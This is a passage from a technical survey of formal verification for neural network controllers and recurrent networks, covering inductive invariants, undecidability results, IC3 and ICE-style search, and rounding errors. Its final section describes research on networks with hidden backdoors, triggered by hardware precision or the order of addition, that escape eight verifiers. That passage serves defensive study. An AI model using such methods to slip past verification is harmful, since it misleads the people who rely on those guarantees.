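- *Network check:* I(s) and a = c(s) ⇒ Bridge(s, a)
- *Environment check:* Bridge(s, a) and Env(s, a, s′) ⇒ I(s′)

The method is sound. Take any state s in I, let a be the network's output there, and let s′ be any possible successor. The network check puts (s, a) in the bridge, and the environment check then puts s′ in I. ∎

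It is also complete in the sense that if I is inductive, a suitable bridge exists, namely "I(s) and a = c(s)". This bridge doesn't help in practice, because the environment check then contains the whole network again. A useful bridge has to be simpler than the network but precise enough for the environment check to succeed.

### A counter that needs both inputs and outputs

Zhou and Tripakis show how precise it must be with a counter that runs from 0 to 3 and then restarts. The state s is a whole number, initially 0. The environment resets s to 0 if the network's output a is at least 0, and otherwise adds 1. The network outputs −1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when s is 3. For other values of s, it may output either. The candidate invariant is 0 ≤ s ≤ 3.

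A bridge that mentions only outputs can't pass both checks. The network produces both −1 and 1, so any such bridge must allow both values to pass the network check. The tightest one is "a = −1 or a = 1", and it fails the environment check because it allows s = 3 with a = −1, which leads to 4. The network never produces that pair, but the bridge doesn't record which output belongs to which state.

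A bridge over inputs and outputs keeps the pairs together:

(0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and a = −1) or (s = 3 and a = 1)

The counter moves to 1, 2 or 3 from the pairs on the left and to 0 from the pair on the right. Both checks succeed.

### Building the bridge by splitting

The algorithm builds such a bridge automatically. It keeps a list of pieces of the candidate, which at first contains only I itself:

1. Take a piece p from the list, and use a network verifier to calculate a range ψ that contains every output for inputs in p.
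2. Use an SMT solver to check whether every state in p, combined with every action in ψ, leads back into I. If so, add "p and ψ" to the bridge.
3. If instead every such combination leads outside I, stop and report that I is not inductive.
4. Otherwise, split p into smaller pieces and put them on the list.

If the list becomes empty, I is inductive. The network check needs no separate run, because each ψ contains all the outputs for its piece. The environment check breaks into one small query per piece, and these can run in parallel.

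On the counter, the whole range 0 to 3 gives outputs from −1 to 1, which is too loose. Halving the range gives {0, 1}, which succeeds, and {2, 3}, which fails for the same reason. Splitting {2, 3} into {2} and {3} makes both succeed, so the resulting bridge has three pieces.

Step 3 prevents a hopeless search for a better bridge. A failed environment check alone does not refute I, because a better bridge might succeed. But if a whole piece of I leaves I under every output in the calculated range, it also does so under the network's real output, which refutes I.

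The algorithm may still run forever. Suppose the network is a = ReLU(1 − s), the environment is s′ = s + 0.1a, and the candidate is 0 ≤ s ≤ 1. The candidate is inductive, since s′ = 0.9s + 0.1 never exceeds 1. But on the piece from 1 − ε to 1, the network's outputs range from 0 to ε, so the check has to allow s = 1 with a = ε. That gives s′ = 1 + 0.1ε, which is outside the candidate. This happens for every ε > 0, so splitting never ends. A person can avoid the problem by choosing a candidate whose successors all lie slightly inside its boundary.

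In an uncertain environment, a state can also have one successor outside I and another inside. I is then not inductive, but the algorithm can't show this. Step 2 fails on every piece that contains the state, and step 3 fails because one successor lies inside I, so the algorithm keeps splitting without reaching either answer.

### The maze experiments

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object that moves in a plane. The network reads its position (x, y) and outputs (a, b), and the new position is (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The object must stay between 0.22 and 0.98 horizontally and between 0.54 and 0.98 vertically. The candidate is a slightly smaller box, from 0.25 to 0.95 and from 0.55 to 0.95. They used it for nine networks with two layers each, and compared the bridge method with an SMT solver working on the combined check:

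| Neurons per layer | Combined check | With a bridge | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.73 s | 12 |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.42 s | 8 |
| 64 | over 1 hour | 0.76 s | 15 |
| 128 | over 1 hour | 2.21 s | 64 |
| 512 | over 1 hour | 3.04 s | 60 |
| 1,024 | over 1 hour | 1.94 s | 38 |

In a second version, an uncertain factor between 0.5 and 1 scaled each movement. The combined check timed out at 56 neurons per layer, while the bridge method took at most 5.23 seconds and proved the candidate inductive for all nine retrained networks. The gap for uncertain environments therefore did not appear.

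In the first version, the method proved the candidate inductive for every network except the one with 128 neurons per layer, where it found that the candidate is not inductive. This does not show that the network is unsafe, and the star-set tool NNV proved the same network safe for 50 steps. Zhou and Tripakis write in their appendix that their tool verified safety in all tested scenarios, which overlooks this case.

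NNV failed on the networks with 40 and 512 neurons per layer because the sets it computed grew beyond the safe region. The invariant proves these networks safe at every step, so supplying it was useful even for a horizon of 50 steps.

The width of the network hardly affected the running time. The number of state variables probably matters much more, because each split halves a box along every dimension. This gives four pieces in the maze but 1,024 with ten state variables. The experiments had only two state variables, and the shape of the invariant was easy to guess.

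### Controllers for communication networks

In whiRL 2.0, the person chooses the property, the relevant inputs and the kind of bound, and the tool finds the bound's value by binary search, as it did for Aurora's sending rate. Amir and colleagues chose communication systems because their neural networks are of moderate size and an engineer can reason about what each input means.

For properties over several decisions, whiRL searches for a violation within k steps of an initial state, then tries the induction step for the same k, and raises k if neither settles the question. To prove that something eventually happens, it checks whether k successive states can all lack the desired behaviour. If they can't, the behaviour occurs at least once in every k successive states. The tool used this check to prove that Aurora eventually reacts to lasting good or bad conditions.

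Amir and colleagues also examined whether Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, lowers the resolution under poor conditions before the download ends. Their earlier tool could neither prove nor refute this property. whiRL 2.0 proved it with k = 1 in about 20 minutes, assuming that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

The third system, DeepRM, assigns computing jobs to a cluster with ten processors and ten units of memory. It should wait when no resources are free, but the earlier tool had found cases where it does not. In whiRL 2.0, a user can mark inputs as irrelevant, and the solver then lets them take any value. With the resource levels marked as irrelevant, the tool proved within seconds that when all queued jobs are identical, DeepRM always ranks scheduling the second job above waiting. The earlier counterexamples were therefore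 typical. This proof did not need an invariant over time, but it did need a person to suspect which inputs don't affect the network's choice.

### Obligations from a proof about the physics

The maze has a simple environment that moves in steps. Real machines move continuously, and a car can crash between two decisions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a safety proof of the physical system and derive from it what the network has to do. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix decisions with motion described by differential equations. Their method, VerSAILLE, has four steps:

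1. A person writes a *control envelope*, a description of every action that a safe controller may choose in each state.
2. In the proof assistant KeYmaera X, the person proves that any controller within the envelope is safe forever. The proof includes an invariant.
3. A tool turns the envelope into a formula about the current state and the chosen action.
4. A network verifier searches for a state in the invariant where the network's action violates this formula.

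If the verifier finds no counterexample, the safety proof also applies to the network. Step 4 doesn't involve motion, because step 2 has already dealt with it. The envelope serves as a bridge predicate, except that a person writes it.

Suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s² and decides once a second. It is 30 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s. If it holds its speed, after one second the gap is 20 metres and the stopping distance is 10 metres, so the envelope can allow this. If it accelerates at 5 m/s², the gap is 17.5 metres and the closing speed is 15 m/s. Stopping would then take 22.5 metres, so the envelope must forbid it. The network may choose among the permitted actions, for instance to save fuel.

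These formulas contain terms such as v², which most network verifiers can't process. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curved condition between piecewise linear bounds from *OVERT*. Mosaic divides the inputs into regions so that the verifier doesn't explore the same region repeatedly. It then checks any apparent violation against the original formula, which is manageable because a ReLU network is linear within a small enough region. In principle, the method always gives the correct answer for piecewise linear networks and polynomial conditions.

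The main test used networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The envelope and the invariant came from earlier work on the aviation system that the networks imitate. For an intruder in level flight, the tool proved the networks safe in about 20 minutes each when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend". In the other six cases it found them unsafe, and took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to list all the regions with violations. In one example, a network reverses its advice from climbing to descending, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

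The two safety proofs exclude the advice "clear of conflict", and a partial search found violations in both cases when the intruder climbs or descends. The networks have 270 neurons, far fewer than the 2,048 in the largest maze network. But the maze had only two state variables and no continuous motion, so the sizes are hard to compare.

### A proof built from scratch

Teuber and colleagues could reuse a published proof, but Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) had to write their own in *Vancomycert*, for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, so the invariant is that its concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit L.

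The network's obligation is that, for every concentration c up to L,

c + (highest rise caused by the chosen dose) ≤ L

In the model, the highest rise in concentration is a constant times the dose, so the condition is linear in the network's output and Marabou can check it. The rest of the proof is in the proof assistant Rocq, and it requires the interval between doses to be long enough for each dose to reach its peak. The concentration from earlier doses can then only decline after the next decision, so it is still at most L at that point and the same argument applies. The proof therefore covers any number of doses, and an engineer can insert the constants for an individual patient.

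The printed theorem adds up the effects of the controller's doses but leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, even though it allows a starting concentration of up to L. Adding the initial drug as another declining term should fix the proof. The proof also covers only overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would pass. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients. They say that deriving and proving such obligations takes considerable time.

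### When the memory has no meaning

Unlike gaps, speeds and drug concentrations, the memory of a recurrent network has no units, and people have no theories about it. If a controller carries 32 trained numbers from step to step, nobody can say from experience which combinations are safe. A bound on the environment alone is often not enough, because the next action also depends on the memory. Hosseini and colleagues computed invariants for recurrent agents from the reachable states, partly to avoid this difficulty.

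A person could still supply the half of the invariant that describes the environment. The network would then have to choose a permitted action for *every* memory in some box that no step leaves. A GRU always has such a box, because each new memory number is a weighted average of the old one and a number between −1 and 1. A memory that starts at 0 therefore stays between −1 and 1 whatever the weights are. A verifier could treat the memory as an extra input with that range, so nobody would have to interpret it.

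This works only if the network's action is safe even for memories that never occur. Otherwise someone must find a tighter set of memories, and the objection applies again. Splitting the box helps little, because halving it once along each of 16 memory dimensions produces 65,536 pieces.

Optimisation can also take the place of interpreting the network. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) extends one such method to controllers with recurrent networks. A person chooses the general form of a function of the system's state, and a solver finds coefficients that prove stability, meaning that the system settles back to its resting state. This resembles the template view, but the sets have curved boundaries instead of straight ones.

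### Candidates from a computer

Much recent work has a computer propose the candidate invariant but still checks it rigorously. A common form of candidate is a *barrier certificate*, a function that is at most zero on the initial states, positive on the error states, and never goes from at most zero to positive in a permitted step. The states where it is at most zero form a safe inductive invariant.

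*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a learner trains a second network as the certificate, using sampled states. A solver then searches all states for violations, and the learner retrains on any that the solver finds. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines training and checking by training on whole sets of states, so that a training error of zero is itself the proof. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, caution that exact checks of learned certificates are difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. They train the controller and its certificate together, which doesn't help someone assessing a finished controller.

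Some work on "control invariant sets" addresses a different problem from verifying a given controller. In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026), a network is part of the model of the machine, and the control action can be chosen freely. The result shows where a safe action always exists, but not that a given controller chooses it. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) lists computing time for high-dimensional systems as a problem for future research.

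Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, start from a finished controller without memory. They treat the controller and the physics as one network and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether one step maps a box of states into itself. The verifier now accepts multiplication and functions such as sine, which removes part of the obstacle that led Zhou and Tripakis to the bridge.

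Few systems have an invariant shaped like a box, so Song and colleagues change the coordinates. They train an invertible network to translate between the real state and new coordinates. The candidate invariant is a fixed cube in the new coordinates, which corresponds to a curved set of real states. Training penalises sampled states that leave the cube within three steps. The verifier then checks that every state in the cube is still there after one step. If the check succeeds, the curved set is inductive too, because translating a state, taking a step in the new coordinates and translating back gives the same result as taking the step directly.

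The method succeeded for all 45 controllers that Song and colleagues trained: 20 for a pendulum with two state variables, 20 for a cart with a pole and four variables, and five for an aircraft with six. A rival method found no invariant for any of them, but Song and colleagues had switched off the controller adjustments it normally makes during the search.

The success rate measures only how often the one-step condition holds. The search doesn't require the set to contain particular initial states or avoid particular error states, although experts choose roughly where the set should lie and how large it should be. A single resting state would count as an invariant if the controller keeps the system there, so the size of the set matters. The sets had between 52% and 73% of the volume the experts preferred for the pendulum, between 4% and 150% for the cart, and at most 0.025% for the aircraft.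 The aircraft sets are about as wide as the experts wanted in several dimensions, but so thin and slanted that they fill only about 0.3% of the smallest box around them. A recurrent controller with 16 memory numbers would add 16 dimensions to the aircraft's six.

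## Whether an invariant can be found, and what a failed search shows

Every safe network has a safe inductive invariant, because its set of reachable states is one. A search can still fail, either because the tool cannot represent a suitable set or because it never finds one.

These are separate difficulties. The reachable set of the fading memory h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), with inputs from −3 to 3, has the simple description 0 ≤ h < 6, but building it up round by round never finishes. Conversely, a counter h′ = ReLU(h + 1) that starts at 0 reaches infinitely many separate points, but if the only error state is h = 0.5, the larger set "h = 0 or h ≥ 1" is a safe inductive invariant with just two pieces.

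### Why no algorithm decides every case

A Turing machine is a model of a computer with finitely many instructions and a tape of unlimited length. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. In 1995, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine. If the error states are the memories that represent a halted machine, a network that simulates a machine is safe exactly when that machine never halts. So no algorithm can decide safety for every recurrent network.

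In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) sketch such a reduction for a closed loop whose network has no memory. The loop's state stores the tape on each side of the machine's reading head as a real number. For example, 0.101 can store the symbols 1, 0, 1. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting the first digit moves on to the next symbol, and dividing by 10 makes room for a new one.

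Reading the first digit is delicate because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, which can't jump from 0 to 1. Hosseini and colleagues point out that a 2022 version of the proof by Akintunde's group mistakenly relies on such a jump. Leaving gaps between the stored values avoids the problem. If all digits are 0 or 1, a number that starts with 0 is at most 0.0111…, and a number that starts with 1 is at least 0.1. The continuous function ReLU(20v − 1) − ReLU(20v − 2) is 0 up to v = 0.05 and 1 from v = 0.1, so it reads the first digit of every stored value correctly.

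In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) give a proof that needs only whole numbers. They simulate a machine with two counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, or jumps to another instruction if a counter is 0. Halting is undecidable for these machines too.

The state consists of the line number p and the counters c and d. The network has a small group of neurons for each line. For line 5, such a group could calculate

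a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − 5) − ReLU(5 − p))

which is 1 at line 5 and 0 at every other line. If the instruction there is "add one to c", the network adds a to both c and p. If it is "jump to line 9 if c = 0", the network calculates z = ReLU(a − c), which is 1 only at line 5 with c = 0, and replaces p with p + a + 3z.

The complete network needs three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. The environment only returns each output as the next input, so the loop behaves like a recurrent network. The loop starts from a single state and receives nothing from outside, so the difficulty does not come from uncertain inputs.

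Bounding a network's memory does not make safety decidable either. Bollig constructs a network whose memory holds the probability that a randomised automaton is in each of its states. These numbers always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so these constraints form an inductive invariant. But no algorithm can decide for all such networks whether some input word raises the output to 1/2. The difficulty is finding an invariant precise enough to prove safety.

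### Some safe networks have no invariant that a tool could check

Undecidability also limits what a template can express. Suppose every safe ReLU network had a safe inductive invariant made of finitely many regions, each given by linear inequalities with rational coefficients. For a network whose initial states, error states and input assumption are also linear, an algorithm could alternate between two searches:

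1. List all sets of this form one by one, and check the three conditions for each.
2. Check all runs of one step, then two steps, and so on, for an error.

Each individual check takes finite time. The first search would eventually succeed on every safe network, and the second on every unsafe one. The algorithm would therefore decide safety for all of them, which is impossible. So some safe networks have no safe inductive invariant of this form. ∎

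The same argument applies to any other form of invariant that a computer can list and check, including sets with curved boundaries given by polynomials, so no single template can cover every safe network. The proof does not show how often this matters in practice. The networks in the undecidability proofs encode programs in their weights, and training on data may rarely produce anything like them.

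### What a computer can decide

The second of these searches will find an error if there is one, given enough time. But on a safe network, a search for errors alone never ends, so running it longer can't prove that the network is safe.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that the search always ends for piecewise linear systems when the horizon is fixed. The computation can still be very large. Akintunde and colleagues prove that verifying bounded properties of a network in an uncertain environment is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

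The one-step check is also decidable, and for ReLU networks with linear conditions it is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in the original proof and identifies the number of ReLUs as the source of the difficulty. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends membership in NP to all piecewise linear activation functions.

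The proof of hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has m yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", that must all be true. Let each variable be an input r between 0 and 1. In Bollig's version, two kinds of neurons are enough:

- ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) equals 0.5 only if r is exactly 0 or 1, and is smaller otherwise.
- ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 0 if the values of A, B and C satisfy the clause, and 1 if they are all 0 or 1 and violate it.

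One layer of memory stores all these ReLU values. The candidate invariant is the set of memories where the sum of the first kind of value minus the sum of the second is less than m/2. Some permitted step leaves this set exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast one-step check that worked for all networks would solve every such puzzle quickly.

A box avoids this difficulty in a network with a single recurrent layer. Each new memory number is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. If the inputs also lie in a box, the signs of the weights determine which corner gives the largest value and which gives the smallest, so the exact check takes two short calculations per memory number. The check becomes hard when the candidate relates several memory numbers to each other, or when the update has several layers. A richer template can therefore be less useful than a box, even if it contains an invariant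 that a box misses, because the check takes too long.

### What finite precision changes

Computers store each number with a fixed number of bits, so a recurrent network running on one has finitely many states. A search for new states must therefore end, which makes safety decidable in principle.

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, calculate how far such a search might have to go. Consider a model with L layers, d memory numbers per layer and b bits per number. If it accepts any input at all, it accepts one that is at most 2^(2Ldb) symbols long, because a longer run must return to an earlier state, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter accepted input. Checking every input up to that length without finding an accepted one would prove that there is none. But for one layer of eight 16-bit numbers, the bound is 2^256, about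 10^77 symbols.

For state-space models whose gates depend on the input, as in Mamba, the problem is PSPACE-complete even with six bits per number. It becomes undecidable again if the precision can grow logarithmically with the input's length, which is enough for a counter, since counting to a million takes only 20 bits.

Most of the verifiers described so far treat memory values as real numbers, so they gain nothing from the finite number of states. But a fixed-precision network is in principle a digital circuit, so hardware verification methods for finding invariants offer another approach.

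### Four causes of failure

Most failed searches have a more ordinary explanation than undecidability. Four causes need different remedies:

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The property is false | A run from an initial state reaches an error when someone replays it | Repair the network, or restrict its inputs |
| The candidate is too weak | A real step leaves the candidate, but no run reaches the state where the step starts | Exclude that state and check again |
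| The template contains no adequate invariant | The required constraints rule out every choice of constants, although the property is true | Use a richer template |
| The solver's relaxation is too loose | The reported step doesn't occur when the network runs | Split into cases, or use an exact solver |

A failed check often comes with a memory h, an input x and a supposed next memory h′. Running the network once on h and x shows whether it produces h′ or whether h′ is an artifact of the relaxation. For example, in the two-input network of Hosseini and colleagues, interval bounds allow the memory z to rise from 0 to 1, but the network returns 0 for every permitted input. If a check returns only "unknown", there is no transition to test, so the query has to go to an exact solver.

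*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) automates this test for networks without memory. Its algorithm merges neurons to obtain a smaller network that over-approximates the original. It runs each counterexample on the original network and splits some merged neurons if the counterexample is false. The process ends because enough splits restore the original network.

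If the step is real, the next question is whether any run reaches h. If an exact bounded search finds such a run, the candidate is wrong because it excludes the reachable state h′, and it has to be loosened. The property may still be true, since only a run that reaches an error state refutes it. If the search finds no run to h within 20 steps, h may still be reachable at step 21. Settling whether h is reachable can be as hard as the original problem, so a weak candidate is often only the most likely explanation for the failure.

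The fading memory shows how to recognise an inadequate template. RnnVerify's straight-line bound must have a slope of at least 3 to pass the first step, but below 2.8 to prove that the output stays below 10 at step 6. No slope meets both requirements, even though the output never actually reaches 6.

A contradiction of this kind doesn't prove by itself that the template is the cause, because a false property also leads to one. About a third of RnnVerify's answers are inconclusive, and these could also have either cause.

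### IC3: excluding bad states step by step

Hardware verifiers use counterexamples to induction to build the invariant. The best-known method is IC3, also called property-directed reachability (PDR), which Aaron Bradley published in 2011. It keeps a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, called frames. F₀ contains the initial states, and each later Fᵢ contains every state reachable within i steps, and possibly others.

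*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) outlines the procedure:

1. Check whether a state in the latest frame can step to an error state.
2. If so, trace backwards through the earlier frames to find states that lead to it. If this chain reaches an initial state, the error is real.
3. If a state on the chain has no predecessor in the frame before it, exclude it, along with as many similar states as possible.
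4. Apply each exclusion to later frames where it still holds, and continue until two successive frames are equal.

Every step from a state in one frame leads to a state in the next, so if two consecutive frames are equal, no step leaves that set. The set also contains no error state, so it is a safe inductive invariant.

An exclusion only has to meet a requirement called relative induction, which is weaker than being inductive by itself. As *Extended CTG Generalization and Dynamic Adjustment of Generalization Strategies in IC3* (2025) describes it, one step from any state that satisfies both the frame and the new constraint must lead to a state that satisfies the constraint. Each query involves only one step, so IC3 needs just one copy of the system, however many frames it builds.

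The delay network h₁′ = ReLU(x), h₂′ = ReLU(h₁), with inputs from 0 to 1, is an easy case. Its error states are those with h₂ above 1. A first query might return the state h₁ = 5, h₂ = 0, which leads to an error. No initial state leads to this state, so IC3 can exclude it. Suppose IC3 also excludes every other state with h₁ above 1. No step can reach these states because the input is at most 1. Two successive frames then both become "h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≤ 1", which completes the proof.

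For the doubling network h′ = ReLU(2h + x), with inputs from −1 to 0, whether IC3 finishes depends on which similar states it excludes together. If it halves the bound after each failure, it never finishes, but if it excludes all positive values at once, the check succeeds immediately.

In a circuit, a bad state is a list of bits, and IC3 generalises by dropping bits from the list. This limits the invariants it can find, which Su and colleagues describe as largely restricted to combinations of simple either-or conditions on the state variables. Their own tool, CIll, prompts a language model for useful assertions and uses bounded search to find counterexamples to the wrong ones.

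IC3's step of dropping a bit has no obvious equivalent for a network's memory. Excluding a single real value leaves infinitely many neighbours, so IC3 needs a rule for choosing which regions to exclude. It also has to answer many queries, each of which may be hard for a large network. In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues listed IC3 as perhaps the most notable tool still to be adapted to neural agents, and there appears to be no published use of it on a neural network. The "property-directed" method of Khmelnitsky and colleagues learns an automaton and is not a form of IC3, despite its name.

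### ICE: learning from steps

ICE, which stands for implications, counterexamples and examples, divides the task between a learner that proposes candidates and a solver that checks them. After each failure, the learner receives one of three kinds of evidence:

- a state that the invariant must contain, such as an initial state
- a state that it must exclude, such as an error state
- a pair (s, s′), meaning that if the invariant contains s, it must also contain s′

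A counterexample to induction is a pair of states (s, s′) in which s satisfies the candidate invariant but its successor s′ does not. The learner can revise the candidate to exclude s or to include s′, without determining whether s is reachable.

Suppose the learner looks for a bound h ≤ c on the fading memory, and the error states are those with h at least 10. It first tries c = 0, and the solver returns the pair (0, 3). Since 0 is the initial state, c must be at least 3. The learner might next try 6.5, halfway between 3 and 10. A memory of 6.5 leads to at most 6.25, so this bound is inductive and the search ends.

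The pairs also avoid the weakness of RnnVerify's binary search on the doubling network, where raising the slope moves the search away from the answer. An ICE learner can also lower the slope, and would find the answer if it tried 0.

It is unclear whether anyone has used ICE to verify a recurrent network, but related methods exist for controllers. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses counterexamples to find a simple program that imitates a neural controller, and an inductive invariant for that program. The network then runs as the controller, and the program corrects any action that would violate the invariant. The guarantee covers the network with these corrections, so it doesn't show that the network would be safe without them.

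### Neural networks as invariants

A neural network can also describe the invariant. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues use this approach to verify hardware designs in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (NeurIPS 2025). They train a network V that assigns a number to each state of the circuit, and the invariant is the set of states where V is at most a threshold κ. To prove that something eventually happens, they also use V as a measure of progress, which must keep falling.

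V has two branches. One calculates m linear functions of the register values, and the other switches each function on or off. The output is the sum of the functions that are on, so V can equal up to 2^m different linear functions in different parts of the state space.

The training resembles ICE. The tool starts with no examples and uses a mixed-integer program to find integer weights that fit the examples collected so far. A second solver checks the candidate on every state of the circuit. If the check fails, the tool adds the offending initial states or steps to the examples and trains again. If no weights fit, either V is too small or no solution exists. The tool then enlarges V and tries again, up to five times.

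Giacobbe and colleagues compared this with three leading hardware verifiers on 634 tasks from 11 designs, with a limit of five hours per task:

| Kind of property | Tasks | Neural invariant | ABC | nuXmv | rIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something bad never happens | 206 | 190 | 206 | 206 | 196 |
| Something good eventually happens | 219 | 192 | 78 | 180 | 110 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | 96 | 154 | 129 |

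The neural method did best when the proof needed a measure of progress. On pure safety tasks, which need only an invariant, it solved fewer than any rival, and all 16 of its failures came from one design. Most safety tasks were easy, since both the neural method and the fastest rival finished 80% of them within a second.

When Giacobbe and colleagues allowed only linear functions, the success rate over all tasks fell from 87% to 48%. This is good evidence that richer forms can prove more, but the figures combine all three kinds of property, so we can't tell from them how many of the safety proofs needed more than a linear function.

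A circuit has finitely many states, and its registers often have a clear structure. For a recurrent network, the method would require finding a V for real-valued memory without that structure. The one-step check would contain the trained update and two copies of V, one for the memory before the step and one for the memory after. Each switch added to V gives the solver more cases to consider.

### Comparisons with known answers

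The experiments described so far don't settle which approach works better. RnnVerify and star sets gave conflicting results on problems whose correct answers were not known in advance, the decision-making network ran for only 110 steps, and the maze controllers had no memory. Hosseini and colleagues tested their bounded methods and their invariant search on different tasks.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes another comparison, by Vinzent and colleagues, on planning problems. Their method groups states according to a list of conditions and checks whether any reachable group is unsafe. It applied to more problems than bounded model checking, but a person had to supply the conditions, so the comparison doesn't measure how well a tool could find them.

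A decisive benchmark would use recurrent networks already known to be safe or unsafe. They could be built with Minsky's technique, mentioned by Bollig, which turns a finite-state machine into an equivalent recurrent network. The designer can calculate the machine's reachable states exactly and plant an error at, say, step 1,000. Some of the safe networks should have a box as an invariant, and others should need a relation between several memory numbers.

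Networks built this way may be unrepresentative of trained ones, so the benchmark should also include small trained networks with low precision. A network with two eight-bit memory numbers has only 65,536 possible states, few enough to search exhaustively. No published benchmark of this kind appears to run both approaches on recurrent networks. If invariant tools returned "unknown" on networks with a known box invariant, the search would be the cause. If they failed only where the invariant relates several numbers, the template would be the more likely cause.

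## What a proved invariant guarantees about the network in use

When the three conditions hold, the proof applies to a mathematical description of the network, usually a function on real numbers, as in Bollig. A device running the network rounds the result of almost every operation, so its memory can drift from the values given by the mathematical description. The device may also receive inputs that the assumption rules out. Either can take the memory outside the invariant, even when the proof is correct.

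### Rounding at the edge of an invariant

Consider the network

h′ = ReLU(0.3h + x), with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1

and let h start at 0. The set of values from 0 to 10/7 is an inductive invariant, because 0.3 · 10/7 + 1 = 10/7. Now suppose the device rounds every result to two decimals. With an input of 1 at every step, the memory develops as follows:

| Step | Exact memory | Memory on the device |
|---|---|---|
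| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 1.417 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 1.4251 | 1.43 |

At step 5, the device calculates 0.3 · 1.42 = 0.426, rounds this up to 0.43 and adds 1 to get 1.43. This is outside the invariant, since 10/7 is about 1.4286. If the error states are those with h above 10/7, the device reaches an error state even though the proof is correct for real numbers. Ordinary computers keep about 7 or 16 digits, so the excess is much smaller, but the same can happen whenever an invariant leaves no margin for rounding error.

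A margin solves the problem here. If each step on the device is off by at most δ, and the memory's weight on itself is w, with 0 ≤ w < 1, then raising the upper bound by δ/(1 − w) gives a set that is inductive on the device. One step shrinks the extra room to wδ/(1 − w), and the error adds back at most δ, which brings the total to at most δ/(1 − w). In the example, δ is 0.005 and the bound rises to about 1.436. The inductive proof needs only a limit on the rounding error of a single step, whereas an unrolled proof has to follow the errors through all of its copies of the network.

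The margin grows as w approaches 1. With w = 0.999 it is 1,000 times δ, and with w = 1 or more this method gives no margin. The doubling network h′ = ReLU(2h + x) is the extreme case, because its only safe inductive invariant is h = 0. That small network calculates the 0 exactly, but in a larger one the 0 might be the difference between two long sums. Rounding could then turn it into 2^−53 (about 10^−16), and the memory would exceed 1 after 54 doublings.

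### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. For an existing network, they searched for inputs that an exact verifier wrongly reports as robust. For verifiers that only calculate bounds, they constructed a network whose weights make the verifier give a wrong answer.

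The order of operations matters as well as the precision. In double-precision arithmetic, the next number after 2^53 is 2^53 + 2, so 2^53 + 1 rounds back to 2^53. The sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 therefore gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs they process at once.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to hide backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. An added neuron calculates the sum, and the result determines whether the network gives normal or wrong labels. Accuracy was 98.11% in some environments and 0.11% in others. One version failed when PyTorch processed one image at a time on a graphics processor, but worked normally with ten at a time.

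They then ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight missed a backdoor that depends on the precision of the device, and four missed a second that some combinations of library and hardware activate. All eight also missed a third backdoor that depends on a rare order of addition, but none of the tested environments activated it.

These networks were designed to deceive, so the results don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an honestly trained network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested both kinds. The certifier calculates how fast the gap between two scores can change, and accepts an image if no permitted change could close the top score's lead. Its developers had formally verified it, and it uses exact fractions.

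For three naturally trained image classifiers, Murray's search found no false certificates at the usual sizes of input change, but it did find some for changes between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, it found them for larger changes, between 4 × 10^−4 and 9 × 10^−3.

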